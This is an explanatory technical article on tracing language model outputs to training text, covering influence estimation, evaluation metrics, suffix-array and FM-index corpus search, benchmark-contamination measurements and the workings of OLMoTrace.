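# Tracing language model outputs to training text by corpus search and lexical retrieval

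## What does it mean to trace an output to training text?

Training-data attribution is any method that links a language model's output to particular documents in its training text. Researchers use it to find where a model learned a fact or an unwanted behaviour, to clean up training data, and to work out who deserves credit when an answer draws on someone's writing. Some methods use the model and the mathematics of its training to estimate which documents changed its predictions. Others search the text without using the model, looking for exact phrases, shared words or similar meaning.

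A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens; if each word counts as one token, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" is a 6-gram. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's parameters (billions of numbers) so that it predicts the next token across a huge collection of documents, mostly web pages. In *post-training*, they turn this text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, comparisons between answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.1 billion documents for pretraining, 34 billion more tokens for an intermediate stage, and 1.6 billion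 for post-training. Post-training therefore accounts for less than 0.05% of the tokens.

### Match, support and influence

Suppose a model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw". *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to illustrate why tracing an output is difficult. A pretraining corpus may state the fact in dozens of differently worded articles, alongside statements about where other people were born. We can't say which of these is *the* source until we define what a text has to do to count as one.

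A document *matches* an output if it shares wording with it. It *supports* the output if it states or entails the output's claim. It *influenced* the output if training on it changed the output's probability. A document can have any one of these relations to an output without the others. They are easy to confuse because an ordinary encyclopedia sentence, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867", may well have all three.

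A training page can match an output without supporting it or having much influence on it. Suppose a model outputs "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and its training data includes a quiz page that prints "True or false: Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". All six words of the output match, but the page doesn't support the output because it doesn't say whether the sentence is true. Suppose also that training reaches the page late, when the model already gives "Warsaw" a probability close to 1. Training on the page then barely changes that probability.

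The sentence "The only person to win Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry is a native of Poland's capital" is an example of support alone. A reader with a little background knowledge can infer Curie's birthplace from it, though it shares only the word "in" with the output. A small model that fails to connect the description with the name will be no more likely to answer "Warsaw" after training on it. Such indirect support makes it harder to compile a list of correct documents. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu, and that the labels in the paper's real-fact dataset mostly miss such sentences.

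Influence alone is the least intuitive case. A training sentence such as "Most Polish scientists of the nineteenth century came from the country's largest city" could nudge the model towards "Warsaw" for any scientist it associates with Poland, even though the sentence doesn't mention Curie or use the word "Warsaw", and entails nothing about any individual.

Real cases are common but messier than that one. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) scored 365 million training passages by their estimated influence on the factual predictions of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model correctly completed a prompt about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", but the top-ranked passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. For a prompt about the native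 language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" only a good guess.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, counted how often this happens. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia and looked at the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence on each fact. Only 19% of these named both entities in the fact. Another 66% named just one, as a sentence about Warsaw that never mentions Curie would. Some of that gap is an artefact of the estimate. Verbless fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22% of the sentences, and the team blames a normalisation step that inflates the scores of very short texts.

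They also ran a retraining experiment that does not depend on the estimate. They removed every sentence they could find that named both entities of a fact (and, for rarer entities, sentences that named one), then trained the model again. Accuracy on facts with at least ten such sentences in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. This drop probably understates how much the sentences mattered, because the filter missed some ways of naming an entity, and because deleting an entity also removes it as a wrong answer the model might give to other questions. Even so, the model got many facts right without most of the text that states them.

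### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Some of the confusion comes from the word "attribution", which two research communities use for different projects. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish them in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. *Corroborative attribution* means finding a document that supports the output by exact match, valid paraphrase or textual entailment. The document need not come from the training data, and it doesn't matter which model produced the output. If a different model also wrote "Warsaw", the same documents would corroborate it. *Contributive attribution* considers only training documents, and it compares the model with a counterfactual one trained without the document.

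There is more than one way to make that comparison. Suppose that leaving out a document lowers the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.9 to 0.6. Measured by probability, the document contributed, even though "Warsaw" is still the model's most likely answer. Worledge and colleagues propose a stricter test alongside this one, in which a document contributes only if the counterfactual model's answer no longer supports the original claim. A change from "Warsaw" to "Poland" would count, but a change to "the capital of Poland" would not.

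Influence, then, is the contributive relation, and support is a corroborative one. The framework also classes exact match as corroborative, but the quiz page above would pass an exact-match test without corroborating anything, which is a good reason to treat match as a separate relation. The same paper also combines relations, suggesting that an output might count as memorised if a training document matches it exactly and had a large influence on it.

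### Estimating influence from gradients

Gradient-based methods try to measure influence without retraining. The *loss* on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, and the *gradient* of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved. Write g(d) for the gradient on a training document d, and g(q) for the gradient on the query q, here the word "Warsaw" after its prompt. One training step on d shifts the parameters by −η g(d), where η is a small step size, and to a first approximation this changes the loss on the query by −η g(q) · g(d). A large positive dot product therefore means that a step on d makes "Warsaw" more probable, and a negative one means that it makes "Warsaw" less probable. A method called TracIn adds up such products over several checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points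 in training). *Influence functions* insert a correction:

score(d, q) = g(q) · H⁻¹ g(d)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. (Papers differ on the sign.) The score estimates the *leave-one-out effect*: how much the loss on the query would change if one retrained the model from scratch without d.

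Influence functions require a lot of computation and storage. A gradient has one entry per parameter, so a single document yields billions of numbers, and the Hessian has that many rows and columns. For n documents and p parameters, Akyürek and colleagues estimate that the naive computation takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. Practical methods therefore approximate the Hessian and usually compress the gradients as well. Chang and colleagues compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, and their index of 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes. At the same rate, an index of OLMo's training set, which has nearly nine times as many documents, would take up about 750 terabytes. Gradients also depend on the model's parameters, so a new model needs a new index.

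Approximations that take less compute also predict the results of retraining rather poorly. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and compared the predicted effects of leaving data out with the measured effects across 400 retrained models. TrackStar, the compressed method that Chang and colleagues developed, reached a rank correlation of 0.18. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more carefully and skipped the compression in this test, reached 0.26. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, reached 0.98. So influence is predictable, at least for a small model in a short fine-tuning run, but the accurate method requires the training run and its saved intermediate states, which outsiders seldom have for a pretrained model.

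Liu and colleagues judged influence functions intractable at trillions of tokens, so they built OLMoTrace, a tool that shows users where phrases in a model's answer occur in its training data. It searches for shared wording using a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the corpus, and the index files are kept on 40 terabytes of disk. The tool relies on the heuristic that documents which share wording with an output are likely to have influenced it, but Liu and colleagues warn users not to read a retrieved document as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. In the terms above, the tool establishes match, but not support or influence.

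Software for computing gradients has improved a good deal since then. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran several gradient-based methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors. However, each timed run scored only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. Large models are now manageable, but the size of the corpus is still the obstacle because every document needs its own gradient. *Influcoder* (2026) describes one attempt to avoid this by training a compact text encoder to imitate the rankings that gradients would give.

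### MRR and Recall@k

Akyürek and colleagues gave the name *fact tracing* to the task of finding the training documents that taught a model a given fact. A method returns a ranked list of *proponents*, the documents it holds responsible, and the evaluator checks the list against a set of correct ones. Suppose the whole corpus consists of five documents, and a method ranks them like this for the Curie query:

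| Rank | Document | States or entails the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most Polish scientists of the nineteenth century came from the country's largest city. | No |
| 2 | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | Yes |
| 3 | True or false: Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | No |
| 4 | Pierre Curie was born in Paris. | No |
| 5 | The only person to win Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry is a native of Poland's capital. | Yes |

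*Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) is the average, over all queries, of one divided by the rank of the first correct document. The Curie query scores 1/2. If a second query had a correct document in first place, it would score 1, and the MRR over the two would be 0.75. Documents ranked below the first correct one don't affect the score, so the sentence in fifth place could be anywhere from third to last.

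The literature defines *Recall@k* in two ways. Yu and colleagues report the share of all correct documents that appear in the top k. In the table, Recall@3 is then 0.5, since the top three contain one of the two correct documents. Chang and colleagues report the share of *queries* with at least one correct document in the top k, so the Curie query counts as a full success at k = 3. The two measures can differ greatly when a fact has many correct documents. In one test on invented facts, Akyürek and colleagues report that 99.5% of the documents in TracIn's top ten were correct and that its Recall@10 was 8%. Recall here must mean the share of correct documents found, because the share of queries with a correct document in the top ten would have been close to 100%.

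Both measures also depend on how many wrong documents are among the candidates. In tests by Chang and colleagues, TRAK, another gradient-based method, had an MRR of 0.401 with about 300 distractors per query and 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences.

The documents counted as correct are also nearly always the ones that support the fact. This does little harm with invented facts, because only the documents that teach such a fact could have put it into the model. With real facts, however, the evaluator is using support as a proxy for influence. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge this, and their software offers retrieving entailing documents as a proxy test for models too large to retrain many times. In the table, a method that measured influence perfectly might correctly rank the sentence about Polish scientists first, which would halve its score.

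## How can an exact phrase be found among trillions of tokens?

The simplest way to find a phrase is to read the corpus from beginning to end, but this takes too long for modern training data. FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages, has about 1.4 trillion tokens and takes up 6.7 terabytes. A disk that reads 1.2 gigabytes a second would take about an hour and a half to read it all, and each new phrase would require another full read.

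Search tools first build an *index*, a record of where things are in the text, so that later searches are fast. Someone tracing a model's output may need to look up any phrase of any length, and a table of phrases and their counts quickly becomes too large. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Infini-gram* that a table of all the 5-grams (five-token phrases) in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would take up 28 terabytes, and it would still lack counts for six-token phrases.

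### Suffix arrays

A *suffix* of a text is everything from some starting position to the end. "To be or not to be" has six words and therefore six suffixes, one starting at each word. A *suffix array* lists the starting positions in the alphabetical order of the suffixes that begin there:

| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be |
| 3 | 4 | not to be |
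| 4 | 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | 5 | to be |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be |

The suffix array is only the middle column (6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1). It doesn't need to store the suffixes themselves, because they can be read from the original sentence using their starting positions. Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same words next to each other, so all occurrences of a phrase are in consecutive rows. We can count them by finding the first and last of those rows.

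Binary search does this by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining rows. Suppose the phrase is "to be". Row 3 contains "not to be", which comes earlier in the alphabet, so we can rule out rows 1 to 3. The middle of the remaining rows is row 5, which begins with "to be". Row 4 contains "or not to be", so the block starts at row 5. A similar search for the end of the block checks rows 3, 5 and 6. Row 6 also begins with "to be" and is the last row, so the block ends there. The phrase therefore occurs 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 times, and the middle column gives its starting positions, the fifth word and the first.

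Each check halves the number of rows that could contain the boundary, so searching N rows takes about log₂ N checks, and doubling the corpus adds only one more. Six rows take up to three checks, and 1.4 trillion take about 41.

Searching for a long phrase takes little more time than searching for a short one. Each check may have to compare every token of the phrase, but the slow part is fetching data from disk, and a computer usually fetches about 4,000 bytes at a time, which is enough for a long passage. Liu and colleagues report that counting a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens took 19 milliseconds on average, whether the phrase had five tokens or a thousand.

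### Infini-gram

The drawback of a suffix array is its size. *Koala* (2023), which describes a search tool for pretraining corpora, says the array is four to eight times the size of the text and impractical for large data. The tool used a compressed version instead. A year later, infini-gram made the uncompressed version practical by indexing tokens rather than characters and keeping everything on disk.

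Infini-gram first converts the corpus into token numbers. With a vocabulary of fewer than 65,536 tokens, each number fits in two bytes. The suffix array stores one pointer per token, and a five-byte pointer can address any position in a text of up to about 550 billion tokens. The index therefore takes seven bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for RedPajama, an open training corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues built this index in about two days on a single machine with 128 processors and a terabyte of memory.

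Sorting the suffixes requires reading the text in random order, which is fast enough only if the text fits in memory. RedPajama takes up 2.8 terabytes even when stored as token numbers, so infini-gram splits it into eight *shards* and builds a suffix array for each. To count a phrase, it searches all the shards in parallel and adds up the results. Counts from different corpora can be added in the same way, and the indexes for RedPajama, Dolma, the Pile and C4 together covered 5 trillion tokens. If a corpus and one of its subsets are both indexed, subtracting the subset's count from the corpus's count gives the count for the rest of the corpus.

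Searching needs very little memory because the operating system loads only the parts of the files that the search reads. However, a binary search jumps to a new part of the disk at almost every step, and each jump adds a delay. Infini-gram reduces the average delay about fivefold by telling the operating system in advance which positions the search is likely to read next.

The search that counts a phrase's matches also gives the position of each one. A small extra file lists where each document begins, so another binary search can find the document that contains a match. Users can combine phrases with AND and OR. A search for documents that contain both "Marie Curie" and "Warsaw" would find many statements of her birthplace that a search for one fixed sentence would miss, but also many pages that mention Warsaw for other reasons. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace on an extended version of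 infini-gram.

### Backward search with the FM-index

Seven bytes per token is still expensive for a collection as large as the public web. The University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2026), says an Internet-size index built with earlier methods would cost around $500,000 a month to store. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the storage with an *FM-index*, a structure from 2000 that is common in genetics software. An FM-index stores a compressed rearrangement of the text instead of the text itself, and keeps only a small sample of the suffix array.

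The rearrangement is called the *Burrows-Wheeler transform*. To construct it for "to be or not to be", add an end marker, $, that sorts before every word. Then sort the suffixes as before and write next to each one the word that comes just before it in the sentence:

| Row | Suffix | Preceding word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ | be |
| 2 | be $ | to |
| 3 | be or not to be $ | to |
| 4 | not to be $ | or |
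| 5 | or not to be $ | be |
| 6 | to be $ | not |
| 7 | to be or not to be $ | $ |

The transform is the last column: be, to, to, or, be, not, $. (Nothing precedes the first word, so its row gets the end marker.) We can recover the order of the sentence from this column because repeated words keep their relative order. "To" appears in the last column in rows 2 and 3, and it begins the suffixes in rows 6 and 7. The "to" in row 2 is the same occurrence as the one that begins row 6, and the "to" in row 3 is the one that begins row 7. The orders agree because both depend on the text that follows "to".

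*Backward search* uses this fact to find a phrase from its last word to its first. Take "not to be":

1. The suffixes that begin with "be" are in rows 2 and 3.
2. The preceding word in both rows is "to". These are the first and second "to" in the last column, so they correspond to the first and second rows that begin with "to", which are rows 6 and 7. Both rows begin with "to be".
3. The preceding word is "not" in row 6 and the end marker in row 7, so only row 6 continues the phrase. It has the first "not" in the column, which corresponds to the first row that begins with "not". This is row 4.

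One row is left, so "not to be" occurs once. In general, suppose that rows a to b begin with the part of the phrase found so far, and that w is the next word to the left. The new block of rows runs from

C(w) + rank(w, a − 1) + 1  to  C(w) + rank(w, b)

Here C(w) is the number of entries in the text that sort before w, and rank(w, i) is the number of times w occurs in the first i entries of the last column. In step 2, C("to") is 5, rank("to", 1) is 0 and rank("to", 3) is 2, which gives rows 6 to 7. Each step needs only two ranks, however large the corpus is, and the number of steps depends on the length of the phrase.

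Infini-gram mini applies the method to bytes instead of words, so it doesn't need a tokeniser. In plain English text, each byte is one character. The tool stores the last column in a *wavelet tree*, which gives common characters shorter codes and can compute a rank without unpacking the whole column. The wavelet tree takes up 26% of the size of the text. The tool also keeps every 32nd entry of the suffix array. If a match falls in a row without an entry, the tool steps backwards through the text, one character at a time, until it reaches a row that has one, then adds the number of steps to the position stored there. These entries, and other samples used to rebuild passages, bring the index to 44% of the size of the text.

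### The size and speed of infini-gram mini

Xu and colleagues indexed 45.6 terabytes of text: the Pile, a filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline, and three snapshots from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, taken between January and March 2025. The index takes up 20.1 terabytes. Building it took about 50 days of work on one machine with 128 virtual processors and two terabytes of memory, or 19 hours on 75 such machines in parallel. The team estimates that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte of text, would take 1,200 machine-days. Liu's doctoral thesis, *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (2025), gives a later total of 83 terabytes, which includes the snapshots up to July 2025.

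According to its paper, infini-gram mini's index is 7% of the size of a standard suffix array, meaning one over bytes, which stores a five-byte pointer for every byte of text plus the text itself. Infini-gram's index is much smaller than that because it has only one pointer per token. When Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) ran infini-gram on FineWeb-Edu in *SoftMatcha 2*, the index took up 9.9 terabytes for 6.7 terabytes of text, or about 1.5 times the size of the corpus. Infini-gram mini's index is 0.44 times the size of the corpus, so it would need about 30% as much space as infini-gram's. That is still a large saving, but much smaller than the 7% figure suggests, and much smaller than the twelvefold reduction relative to infini-gram that Liu claims.

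The smaller index is also slower. Counting a ten-character string in DCLM-baseline, which has about 17 terabytes of text, took 0.4 seconds, and counting a 1,000-character string took 25 seconds. Showing a 3,000-character passage took about 4.5 seconds, because the index doesn't contain the text in readable order and the tool must rebuild it character by character. Searching for documents that contain two phrases at once, which infini-gram handles well, is impractical with the smaller index because the tool would have to work out the position of every match.

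### What infini-gram mini found in benchmark data

*Benchmarks* are sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. If the questions and answers are in the training data, a model may do well by remembering them. Xu and colleagues searched for up to 1,000 questions from each of 24 benchmarks. They took overlapping strings of 50 characters from each question, moving along one word at a time, and measured the share of these strings that occur in the corpus. They called a question "dirty" if the share was at least 80%, and "suspicious" if it was between 20% and 80%.

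In DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, were dirty. The figure was 32.6% for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 40.1% for SQuAD, a reading test. The SQuAD result is probably less serious than it looks, because for reading tests the team searched for the passage instead of the question. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so many of them are likely to appear in a web crawl.

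Newer benchmarks were cleaner, though problems from some had begun to appear in web crawls. The January 2025 crawl contained three of the 30 problems in the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 0.2% of the problems were dirty when checked against DCLM-baseline and 5.5% when checked against that crawl.

The team then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, sort the dirty entries by the text surrounding the match. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% came with the correct answer in the same form as in the benchmark, and 10.9% had the question without an answer. In the January 2025 crawl, these shares were 58% and 30.2%. The main source of the GSM8K matches was a dataset that pairs the problems with deliberately wrong solutions to test whether models can spot errors. A few matches were coincidences, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", a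 question from a test of common sense that also appeared in unrelated dialogue.

The results also depend on the 80% cut-off. None of the 1,000 questions from HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, were dirty in DCLM-baseline, but 341 were suspicious. Xu and colleagues measured only how closely questions matched text in the corpus. They did not test whether any model scored higher because of the leaked questions, so the study shows that models had an opportunity to memorise answers, but not how much this inflates scores.

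### SoftMatcha 2

SoftMatcha 2 allows some variation in wording while keeping the speed of a sorted index. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways have similar vectors. A search for "olympics gold medalist" can also return "olympic gold medallist".

SoftMatcha 2 searches for phrases made of similar words by building candidates one word at a time. For "olympics gold medal", it lists the words similar to "olympics" and discards any that don't occur in the corpus. It extends the remaining words with words similar to "gold", discards the two-word phrases that don't occur, and then does the same for "medal". This avoids looking up every combination of similar words, the number of which grows exponentially with the length of the phrase. Most combinations are discarded early because most sequences of words never occur in real text. Yoneda and colleagues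 found that the number of lookups grew 2.3-fold with each extra token, compared with 5.2-fold without this pruning. Over ten tokens, the difference compounds to a factor of more than a thousand.

Each candidate gets a similarity score. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the similarities between the corresponding words, the score is

1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1−cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000

The resulting score is slightly below the lowest of the word similarities. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" have a similarity of 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62. Inserted and deleted words reduce the score further, but only slightly for words like "the" that carry little information.

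SoftMatcha 2 also makes each exact lookup faster. An ordinary binary search over a trillion tokens may read from disk dozens of times. SoftMatcha 2 keeps a thinned-out copy of its sorted list in memory, which works like the guide words at the top of a dictionary page. It uses this copy to find the right part of the full list, then reads only that part from disk. On FineWeb-Edu, 95% of exact searches finished within 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11.05 milliseconds for infini-gram, and 95% of searches with variations finished within 278 milliseconds. But the index takes up 21.6 terabytes, including the text, and took 54 hours to build on one server. Phrases can be at most 12 tokens long.

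An exact search can miss many close variants of a phrase. FineWeb-Edu contains "olympics gold medalist" 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times. But a similar phrase may not support the same claim. In the results, "olympics silver medalist" scored higher than "olympic gold medallist", although it describes a different result. Words used in similar ways are often alternatives to each other, such as two cities or two medals, and swapping them can change what a factual sentence claims.

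Soft matching gave a modest gain over exact matching in finding leaked benchmark questions. Yoneda and colleagues checked 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks against FineWeb-Edu. Exact matching flagged 338 as contaminated, and soft matching added 36 more. The team read these 36 and judged 29 to be real leaks. In 18 of them the wording differed slightly, often by a comma, and in the other 11 the corpus had the same problem with different numbers. Neither method would catch a thoroughly rewritten question, so these results don't show that exact matching finds nearly all leaks.

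### Inverted indexes

Most search engines use an *inverted index*, which lists, for each word, the documents that contain it. To find a phrase, the engine looks up the list for each word in the phrase, keeps the documents that are on every list, and checks whether the words occur in the right order. This works well when at least one word is rare. "To be or not to be" is close to the worst case, since nearly every long English document contains all four distinct words. Yoneda and colleagues note that search time grows in proportion to the frequency of the rarest word. The original SoftMatcha used an inverted index and ran out of memory on corpora of more than 50 billion tokens.

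Inverted indexes are more flexible, however, because they can rank documents by how many of the query's words they contain, in any order, and easily handle combinations of terms. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents WIMBD, a set of tools for examining training corpora. Its search tool uses an inverted index built with Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine. Xu and colleagues estimate that an Elasticsearch index is about twice the size of the text. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes how to build such an index faster by running several copies of Elasticsearch, each on part of the data, and then merging the results.

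WIMBD also has a counting tool that scans a whole corpus in parallel. It can find the most common phrases or identical documents without being given a phrase to look up. Elazar and colleagues applied WIMBD to ten corpora with more than 35 terabytes of data. Over 60% of the documents in the Pile and about half of those in RedPajama were duplicates, in the Pile's case partly because its creators deliberately repeated some sources. A phrase that occurs a hundred times in such a corpus may therefore come from copies of a single page.

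The ROOTS Search Tool covers the 1.6-terabyte multilingual corpus used to train BLOOM, an open language model. In *The ROOTS Search Tool*, Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) describe its exact search and its fuzzy search, which is for users who don't know the precise wording. They called ROOTS the largest corpus that anyone could search this way at the time. Infini-gram mini's first release covered nearly thirty times as much text but offered only exact search.

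### What exact search misses

An exact search can miss copies that differ only trivially from the query. A reprint with a curly quotation mark or a different line break becomes a different sequence of tokens, so the index doesn't count it. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), which uses infini-gram to count how often sentences from books occur in training corpora, therefore treats every count as a minimum. For the same reason, it uses sentences of 10 to 16 words, which are long enough to identify a book but short enough that many copies should be identical.

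Tokenisation causes further misses. Many tokenisers use one token for a word that follows a space and another for the same letters elsewhere, so a phrase in the middle of a sentence may not match the same phrase after an opening bracket. Infini-gram is also case-sensitive. When Yoneda and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for 400 phrases, infini-gram found no match for 12.3% of them. Their own exact search, which matches whole words, found no match for 5.8%, and their soft search found none for 2.3%. Infini-gram mini avoids the token problem by working on bytes, but it is also case-sensitive.

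Paraphrase is a bigger obstacle. Yoneda and colleagues had a language model reword sentences from a collection of 10,000 documents, then tried to find the document each sentence came from. Looking up every four-word sequence with infini-gram put the right document first in 65.5% of cases. BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, reached 82.8%, and SoftMatcha 2 reached 84.3%. An exact search can thus often find a reworded source through the short phrases that survive, but ignoring word order worked much better in this test. In a corpus of billions of documents rather than 10,000, a surviving four-word phrase would usually appear in many other documents too.

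Facts are especially hard to find by exact wording. Liu and colleagues used their index as a simple language model, predicting each token from the longest run of preceding tokens found in the corpus. It predicted 47% of the tokens in human-written text correctly. It was good at completing common phrases and long words but poor at predicting the first token of a name. In a sentence such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the name "Warsaw" supplies the fact.

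None of these phrase searches can match a sentence to its translation. "Marie Curie est née à Varsovie" states the same fact as the English sentence but shares only the name with it, and SoftMatcha 2 uses separate word vectors for each language. SoftMatcha 2 also compares individual words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

A count of zero can also mean that the text is in training data the index doesn't cover. For example, the public index that *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* uses leaves out the intermediate stage of OLMo-2's training. A server also returns nothing if it is down or receives a badly formed query, and a script that doesn't check for errors may record that as zero. Searching for a phrase known to be in the corpus is a quick way to rule out such a failure.

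## How does OLMoTrace link an answer to training documents?

Infini-gram looks up a phrase that the user has already chosen. A person tracing a model's answer doesn't know which phrases to choose, and a 450-token answer contains about 100,000 of them, counting every run of consecutive tokens. OLMoTrace finds the phrases that occur in the training data. In April 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) added it to its Playground, a website where anyone can chat with OLMo models. When a user clicks a button under an answer, the page highlights parts of the answer and lists training documents that contain the same wording.

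### The five steps

Suppose an answer of 50 tokens begins "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and moved to Vienna in 1891". The second half is wrong, since Curie moved to Paris. Suppose also that no training document makes this claim, but three documents share some of its wording:

- A: Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867.
- B: The pianist was born in Warsaw and moved to Vienna in 1830.
- C: The bank moved to Vienna in 1891.

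OLMoTrace first looks for *maximal matching spans*. These are stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data and aren't part of a longer stretch that also occurs there. It takes each token as a starting point and finds the longest match from there. If we count each word as one token, some of the results are:

| Starting word | Longest match | Document | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
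| Marie | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | A | Yes |
| Curie | Curie was born in Warsaw | A | No |
| was | was born in Warsaw and moved to Vienna in | B | Yes |
| born | born in Warsaw and moved to Vienna in | B | No |
| moved | moved to Vienna in 1891 | C | Yes |

The matches that start at the other seven words are only the tail ends of these spans. OLMoTrace goes through the matches from left to right and keeps one only if it ends later in the answer than the previous match, which leaves three spans. A span can't continue past a full stop or line break, and it can't begin or end partway through a word.

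The second step discards most of the spans, because a typical answer contains many commonplace ones. For each span, OLMoTrace multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data:

span unigram probability = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

Here p(t) is the share of all training tokens that are t. A span has a low probability if it is long, contains rare words, or both. Suppose that each word in "as it was in the" makes up 1% of the training data, that "Marie" is one word in 50,000 and that "Curie" is one in a million. The five-word phrase then has a probability of 1 in 10 billion and "Marie Curie" has a probability of 1 in 50 billion, so the name ranks ahead of the longer phrase. OLMoTrace keeps the spans with the lowest probabilities, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up. For a 50-token answer, the limit is three spans. Assuming the rest of this answer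 matches only common phrases, OLMoTrace keeps the three spans in the table.

In the third step, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents for each span. If more than ten documents contain the span, it picks ten at random, though Liu and colleagues report that most maximal spans occur no more than ten times.

The fourth step tidies the display by combining snippets from the same document and merging overlapping spans into one highlight. In the example, the first two spans share "was born in Warsaw" and the last two share "moved to Vienna in". OLMoTrace therefore highlights the whole sentence, even though no document contains it and its claim is false. Ai2's *Going beyond open data* (2025), a guide to the tool, says that a highlight may not occur in full in any single document. Users can check whether one contains it by selecting the highlight and reading its documents.

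Finally, OLMoTrace ranks the documents by their BM25 score, a measure of word overlap, using the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the query. This would probably put document A first and the sentence about the bank last. The page labels each document as high, medium or low relevance, and each highlight takes the colour of its most relevant document, so the false sentence about Vienna could get the strongest colour because of a true sentence about Curie's birthplace.

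### Why one lookup finds the longest match

A simple way to find the longest match from "was" would be to look up "was", then "was born", and so on until the count fell to zero. OLMoTrace instead looks up the entire rest of the answer, from "was" to the last word. The training data almost certainly doesn't contain this text, but the search still finds the place where it would belong in the suffix array, the sorted list of every position in the corpus:

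| Text in sorted order | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| was born in Warsaw and moved to Vienna in 1830 | Document B |
| was born in Warsaw and moved to Vienna in 1891 … | The answer |
| was born in Warsaw in 1867 | Document A |

The answer shares its first nine words with the row above and its first four with the row below, so the longest match has nine words. No other row needs to be checked, because the list is sorted. If a row further up shared ten opening words with the answer, every row in between would share them too, including the row just above the answer, which shares only nine. The same reasoning applies to the rows below.

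One search per starting point is therefore enough, however long the match is. A second search finds every place the match occurs, which adds little time because the computer has just read that part of the disk. Searches from different starting points don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

Disk speed then limits how fast the search can run. Each search takes about 40 checks, each check needs two disk reads, and the index has 12 shards, so each token of the answer requires about 960 reads. At 80,000 reads a second, processing a 100-token answer takes about 1.2 seconds. Liu and colleagues turned off infini-gram's advance reading of likely positions because the extra reads slow the search when the disks are already busy.

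The index covers every stage of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct's training data, which totals 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The team timed the tool's first three steps, which are the most demanding, on 98 conversations from internal use of the models. The answers averaged 458 tokens, and the three steps together took an average of 4.46 seconds.

### How relevant are the documents?

Liu and colleagues used the same 98 conversations to test whether the tool shows relevant documents. A human expert rated the relevance of the top five documents for each conversation from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a text about heart attack symptoms would get a 0, one about cancer in general a 1, one about a side effect of breast cancer treatment a 2, and one about a specific symptom of breast cancer a 3.

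The team then had a language model, GPT-4o, rate documents by nearly the same rubric. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on the order. They used its scores to choose better settings for OLMoTrace:

| Settings | Judge | Average score, first document | Average score, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| Early | GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 |
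| Final | GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 |

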